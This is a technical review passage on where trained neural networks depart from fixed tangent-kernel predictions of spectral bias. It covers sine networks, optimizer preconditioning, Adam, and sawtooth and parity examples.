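Tanh and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, gave smoother and more accurate results than ReLU. This would be expected if the eigenvalues fall much faster for smooth activations, so that high frequencies are suppressed more strongly. But the experiment compares only the finished fits, so it does not test the eigenvalues or the order of learning. The output of a ReLU network is made of straight pieces, so it would match a smooth function less closely even if the network learned the frequencies in the same order.

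## Where trained networks depart from the fixed-kernel prediction

The law exp(−λₙt) describes a network whose tangent kernel stays fixed while plain gradient descent trains it. The kernels of ordinary-width networks change during training, and most practitioners use Adam. The law also predicts that rough targets are learned slowly, but a network with a few layers can represent some very rough functions with few neurons.

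### Sine networks that raise their own bandwidth

The factor ω in the first layer of a sine network sets the bandwidth of its kernel at initialization. To test whether ω still limits a network after training, de Avila Belbute-Peres and Kolter fitted a 512 × 512 grey image made of two waves, cos(128πx) + cos(32πy) on [−1, 1]². The fine wave has 128 periods across the image and the coarse wave has 32. Each has a mean square of ½, so a filter that removes high frequencies leaves a mean squared error of 1 if it removes both waves, ½ if it removes only the fine one, and 0 if it removes neither.

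The trained networks ended at the same three levels. They could learn the coarse wave with ω of about 4 or more, and both waves with ω of about 16 or more. During training, however, some networks with a small ω dropped from one level to the next.

Under a fixed Gaussian kernel, the error also falls in steps as training fits one slow mode after another, so the drop alone does not prove that the kernel changed. The weights are better evidence. For small ω, the spectral norm of the first-layer weight matrix (the largest factor by which it stretches any input) grew throughout training. Each unit's frequency is ω times its weight, so this growth raised the bandwidth.

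The fine wave also lies far outside the initial bandwidth. Its frequency is 402 radians per unit length, 25 times the initial bandwidth ω = 16 at which networks began to learn it. A Gaussian kernel with that bandwidth gives the wave e⁻³¹⁶ times the weight of zero frequency, so regression with it would in practice never learn the wave. Deeper layers add higher frequencies at initialization, and the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of weight changes during training.

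The initial bandwidth still mattered. Networks with a smaller ω took longer to reach a lower level, and some never did. De Avila Belbute-Peres and Kolter also trained networks on half the pixels of a photograph, in a checkerboard pattern. The best ω for the held-out pixels was 16, compared with 32 for fitting every pixel. Networks with a larger ω matched the training pixels equally well but filled the gaps with fine-grained noise, as kernel regression does when its length scale is too short.

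### High frequencies that block low ones

Changes in the kernel during training can also hurt learning. In *Spectral Bottleneck in Deep Neural Networks*, Chandravamsi, Shenoy and colleagues (2025) trained a five-layer SIREN on two signals of 65,536 samples, each a sum of three sine waves. The waves in the lower signal were at 25%, 50% and 75% of the highest frequency that the samples can represent, and those in the higher signal were at 85%, 90% and 95%. At intervals during training, Chandravamsi and colleagues measured how much weight the tangent kernel gave to each frequency.

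For the lower signal, the kernel's weight at the relevant frequencies rose and the network fitted the target. For the higher signal, the weight fell steadily and the output stayed near zero. The first layer initially covered about 95 waves over the length of the signal, while even the lower signal contained thousands. The initial kernel therefore gave very little weight to either target, so fitting the lower one probably also depended on the kernel changing.

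An audio clip dominated by high frequencies produced the clearest conflict with the theory. SIREN scored 13.4 decibels on it, the same score as a network that outputs zero everywhere. It missed even the clip's low frequencies, although it can represent them. With a fixed kernel, each mode's error shrinks at its own rate whatever else the target contains, so adding high frequencies cannot stop a network from learning the low ones.

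*Improving Accuracy and Efficiency of Implicit Neural Representations* (2025) contrasts this clip with a recording of Bach, in which low frequencies dominate. The range of values entering the sine units widened during training on the Bach recording, and the network fitted it without difficulty.

Chandravamsi and colleagues fixed the failure by changing only the initial weights. They added Gaussian noise to the weights of the first two layers, with more noise for targets of higher average frequency. By their analysis, the noise in the second layer has about the same effect as raising the frequency factor of the sine. The score on the clip rose to 62.7 decibels, which means a mean squared error about 85,000 times smaller. The average over eleven clips rose from 34.8 to 64.5 decibels.

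The repair changes the kernel at initialization so that its eigenvalues decay more slowly and its weight extends to higher frequencies. The initial kernel is thus a good guide to which networks will struggle with which targets, though it does not predict how the failure develops during training.

### How an optimizer changes the eigenvalues

Suppose that a training method multiplies the gradient by a matrix P before each step. The chain rule then gives the same equation for the error as before, but with the kernel

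$$K_P(x,x')=\big\langle\nabla_\theta f(x),\,P\,\nabla_\theta f(x')\big\rangle .$$

The modes of this new kernel set the order and speed of learning. Plain gradient descent is the case where P is the identity.

Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, work out two choices of P that remove most of the differences in speed. Let J be the matrix whose rows are the parameter gradients at the N examples, divided by √N, so that JJᵀ is the kernel matrix divided by N. The Levenberg–Marquardt method uses P = (μI + JᵀJ)⁻¹ for some positive number μ. The eigenvectors of the kernel matrix stay the same, and each eigenvalue changes according to

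$$\lambda\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{\lambda}{\mu+\lambda}.$$

For the exponential kernel with c = 1, the first mode learns 60 times as fast as the fifth under gradient descent. With μ equal to the fifth eigenvalue, 0.0123, the two rates become 0.98 and 0.5. The Gauss–Newton method takes μ to zero and ignores eigenvalues below a cutoff, so the remaining modes all learn at the same rate.

The cutoff matters most for smooth kernels. For the Gaussian kernel with ℓ = 1, the tenth and later eigenvalues are smaller than the rounding error, so a Gauss–Newton method that works with the kernel matrix must discard those modes.

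Jiang and colleagues tested the formulas on a two-layer network with 80 hidden units. The target was a sum of three sine waves at 100 points of [0,1]. Under Gauss–Newton, the errors at the first ten Fourier frequencies all fell exponentially at nearly the same rate. Levenberg–Marquardt came closer to this behaviour as μ shrank. Fourier modes are not eigenfunctions on an interval, which usually complicates such a measurement, but not here, because every function decays at the same rate if all eigenvalues are equal. Gauss–Newton lost this advantage once the network left the kernel regime.

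In *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs*, Duraisamy trained a tanh network on four sine waves and also extrapolated the 1/k² law to turbulent flow. If the largest and smallest scales differ by a factor of 10,000, the smallest would take 100 million times as long to learn as the largest. This estimate assumes both a fixed kernel and plain gradient descent. A Gauss–Newton method could avoid much of the delay, but each step requires solving a large system of linear equations.

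### Faster training and worse predictions

In the kernel regime, Levenberg–Marquardt changes only the speed of training. Like gradient descent, it takes steps that are combinations of the gradients at the training examples, so both methods end at the same kernel regression fit. In real networks, the two methods' final results differed.

Jiang and colleagues studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but predicts new data well only much later. One explanation is that the network first stays in the kernel regime and generalizes only after leaving it. Consistent with this, a method that finishes the kernel phase quickly shortened the delay on handwritten digits, modular addition and polynomial regression.

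However, the final accuracy was lower. A small transformer reached 45% accuracy on held-out modular arithmetic problems with a Gauss–Newton method, compared with 100% with Adam. On handwritten digits, 2,000 Levenberg–Marquardt steps followed by 20,000 steps of AdamW matched or exceeded the accuracy of AdamW alone. Jiang and colleagues infer that the preconditioned methods keep the network close to the kernel regime. The experiments are consistent with this, but they do not measure how far the kernels moved.

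### What Adam does to the slow modes

Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradient, plus a small constant ε. In the notation above, P is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/(√sᵢ + ε), where sᵢ is the running average of the squared gradient. Unlike the Levenberg–Marquardt matrix, this P generally changes the eigenvectors as well as the eigenvalues, so it can also change the final fit.

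Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay (2026) found in *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* that late in training, Adam's division by gradient size mostly does not equalize the learning speeds. By then, the gradients of 93.5% to 99.9% of the parameters in their two nonlinear networks had shrunk below ε = 10⁻⁸, the constant Adam adds to the divisor. For those parameters Adam divides by nearly the same number, so it behaves like plain gradient descent with a larger step.

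Their networks learned an operator that maps the forcing function f in the equation −u″ = f on an interval, sampled at 128 points, to the solution u. For a single matrix trained by gradient descent, the training data determine the order of learning, because the error at frequency k shrinks at a rate exactly equal to the variance of the forcing at that frequency. If the variance falls like k⁻⁴, frequency 10 takes 10,000 times as long to learn as frequency 1. If the variance is equal at all frequencies (white forcing), they all take the same time.

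Ainslie and colleagues then trained five kinds of model with Adam, on smooth and on white forcing. They computed Adam's kernel over the last 100 of 12,000 steps and checked which of its eigenvectors contained the remaining error. In eight of the ten cases, the training loss levelled off with the error mostly in slow directions. This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because prolonged training removes the error in the fast directions first whatever kernel a network has, and a kernel measured at the end cannot show whether the initial one would have predicted the result.

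The shape of the remaining error is more informative:

- In a Fourier neural operator without nonlinearities, a model that acts on each frequency separately, the eigenvectors were single sine waves when the forcing was smooth. Each frequency had its own learning rate, and high frequencies came last.
- In dense networks, the eigenvectors looked like random directions in the space of sine waves. The error was almost the same at every frequency beyond the lowest, and all those frequencies reached their final error at about the same step.

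The true solution shrinks with frequency, so the relative size of a uniform error grows with frequency, like k⁴ for the smooth forcing. In a plot of relative error, the dense networks would appear to have strong spectral bias, even though they learned all high frequencies at the same rate.

Much also seems to depend on the optimizer. According to *Blockwise Stabilized Adaptive Cubic Regularization with Subsolvers via Recurrence* (2026), Adam and the newer Muon still fit high frequencies far later than low ones because they don't use the curvature of the loss. The paper proposes a second-order method to address this.

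*RepNN* (2026) compares Adam with SOAP, an optimizer that approximates curvature, on oscillating solutions of a differential equation. Switching from Adam to SOAP reduced the test error of one operator network from 0.0149 to 0.00154, but that of a Fourier neural operator only from 0.0277 to 0.0247. Preconditioning speeds up slow modes but cannot raise an eigenvalue of zero. The Fourier neural operator may therefore have improved little because its error lies largely in components it cannot represent.

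### A rough function that a small network can build

For ReLU kernels on a circle, the squared RKHS norm of a wave of fixed amplitude grows like the square of its frequency. Ganguli and Constantinescu compare this norm with the size of the smallest network that can compute the function, and the two measures can differ greatly.

Their main example is the sawtooth. Start with the tent function

$$\tau(z)=2\max(0,z)-4\max(0,z-\tfrac12),$$

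which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of [0,1] and falls back to 0 on the second half. It needs only two ReLU units. Applying τ to its own output doubles the number of peaks, so L layers of two units give 2ᴸ⁻¹ peaks. Ten layers, with 20 units in total, produce 512.

For any fixed depth of the kernel, Ganguli and Constantinescu state that NTK regression needs at least on the order of 4ᴸ examples to learn the sawtooth from noisy data. They compare this with the number of examples the best possible method needs to guarantee learning every network of the sawtooth's size and weight budget, which is between about L³ and L⁴, up to constants and logarithms. For L = 12, the formulas give 17 million for the kernel and between about 1,700 and 21,000 for the best method. The range for the best method omits constant factors, one of which is 144, so the comparison at any particular L is rough.

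The figure of 4ᴸ is also doubtful because the proof takes a lower bound for the hardest function of a given RKHS norm and applies it to the sawtooth, which may be much easier. Counting modes gives a smaller number. When reflected onto the circle, as in the paper, the sawtooth completes 2ᴸ full waves, and 98.6% of its variance lies at that single frequency. (The paper gives 2ᴸ⁻¹, which does not affect the argument.) About 2ᴸ⁺¹ modes have eigenvalues at least as large as those at this frequency, and the fractions of the modes that kernel regression recovers sum to at most the number of examples. The kernel therefore needs on the order of 2ᴸ examples. By the formula for 1/n² decay, recovering 90% of the wave without noise takes about 9.4 · 2ᴸ examples, or 39,000 for L = 12. The requirement still grows exponentially with depth, but the gap between the kernel and the trained network opens at a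 greater depth than the paper suggests.

The best possible method may not be one that anyone can run. Ganguli and Constantinescu could not train a network to fit the sawtooth for L ≥ 5. They tried different depths and widths, residual connections, smooth activations, Adam and a quasi-Newton method, but every run ended at a loss of about 1/12, the error of predicting the average everywhere. They call this a failure of optimization, separate from the number of examples needed. By the formula above, kernel regression needs about 300 noise-free examples for L = 5, so it may well beat the networks in practice at this depth.

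Ganguli and Constantinescu fitted the smooth targets cos(kπz), for k from 1 to 5, with the kernel of a four-layer network and with a trained two-layer network of 2,048 units. With 50 examples, the network had the lower error for k = 1, at 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ against 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ for the kernel. With 5,000 examples, the kernel had the lower error, at about 10⁻¹¹ against about 10⁻⁷ for the network. The gap between the two did not grow with k.

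### Parity, where the trained network wins

Ganguli and Constantinescu used sparse parity to show a gap that gradient-based training can exploit. Each input is a string of d values, all +1 or −1, and the target is the product of the first k values. The learner is not given the positions of these k values. They again used the kernel of a four-layer ReLU network, and compared it with a two-layer ReLU network of 512 units trained with Adam. Predicting zero everywhere gives an error of 1.

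| d | k | Examples | Kernel error | Network error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.005 |
| 30 | 3 | 5,000 | 0.76 | 0.00005 |
| 30 | 4 | 5,000 | 1.07 | 0.00028 |
| 30 | 4 | 10,000 | 1.01 | 0.0000003 |
| 50 | 3 | 5,000 | 1.02 | 0.0056 |
| 50 | 4 | 5,000 | 1.09 | 0.068 |

In the fourth row, the network's error is about three million times smaller than the kernel's. In the last row it is only 16 times smaller, because the network also needs more examples as d and k grow.

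The kernel's failures follow from its eigenvalues. By symmetry, all 27,405 products of four of the 30 positions have the same eigenvalue, so with 10,000 examples the kernel can recover on average at most 36% of each. There are only 4,060 products of three positions, and the kernel's error for k = 3 begins to fall noticeably at 5,000 examples.

On parity, the network does better because its first-layer weights can align with the few positions that matter, which changes its kernel in a way that helps it learn the target. A fixed kernel treats all positions alike, which makes parity hard to learn. The sawtooth shows that a target being hard for the fixed kernel does not guarantee that training will change the network's kernel in a useful way.

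### Order, rates and final error

The departures differ in how they affect predictions of the order in which a network learns the modes, the rate at which it learns each mode, and the error at the end of training.

| Departure | Order of learning | Rates | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel moves, target has strong low frequencies | Usually holds | Initial eigenvalues become unreliable | Can be lower than predicted |
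| Kernel moves, high frequencies dominate the target | Can fail, even for the low frequencies | Fail | Can be far higher than predicted |
| Adam | Follows Adam's own kernel, whose modes need not be frequencies | Change with Adam's step sizes | Can differ |
| Levenberg–Marquardt or Gauss–Newton | Differences between modes shrink or vanish | Follow λ/(μ+λ) in the kernel regime | Unchanged in the kernel regime, often worse outside it |
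| Rough target that a small network can build | Untested here | Untested here | Correct for the kernel, sometimes far too high for the network |

Of the kernel's three predictions, the order in which a network learns functions is the most robust for networks of ordinary width on ordinary targets. The predicted rates are accurate only if the kernel matches the optimizer and the stage of training. The predicted final error is the least reliable, since it can be too high or too low by many orders of magnitude.
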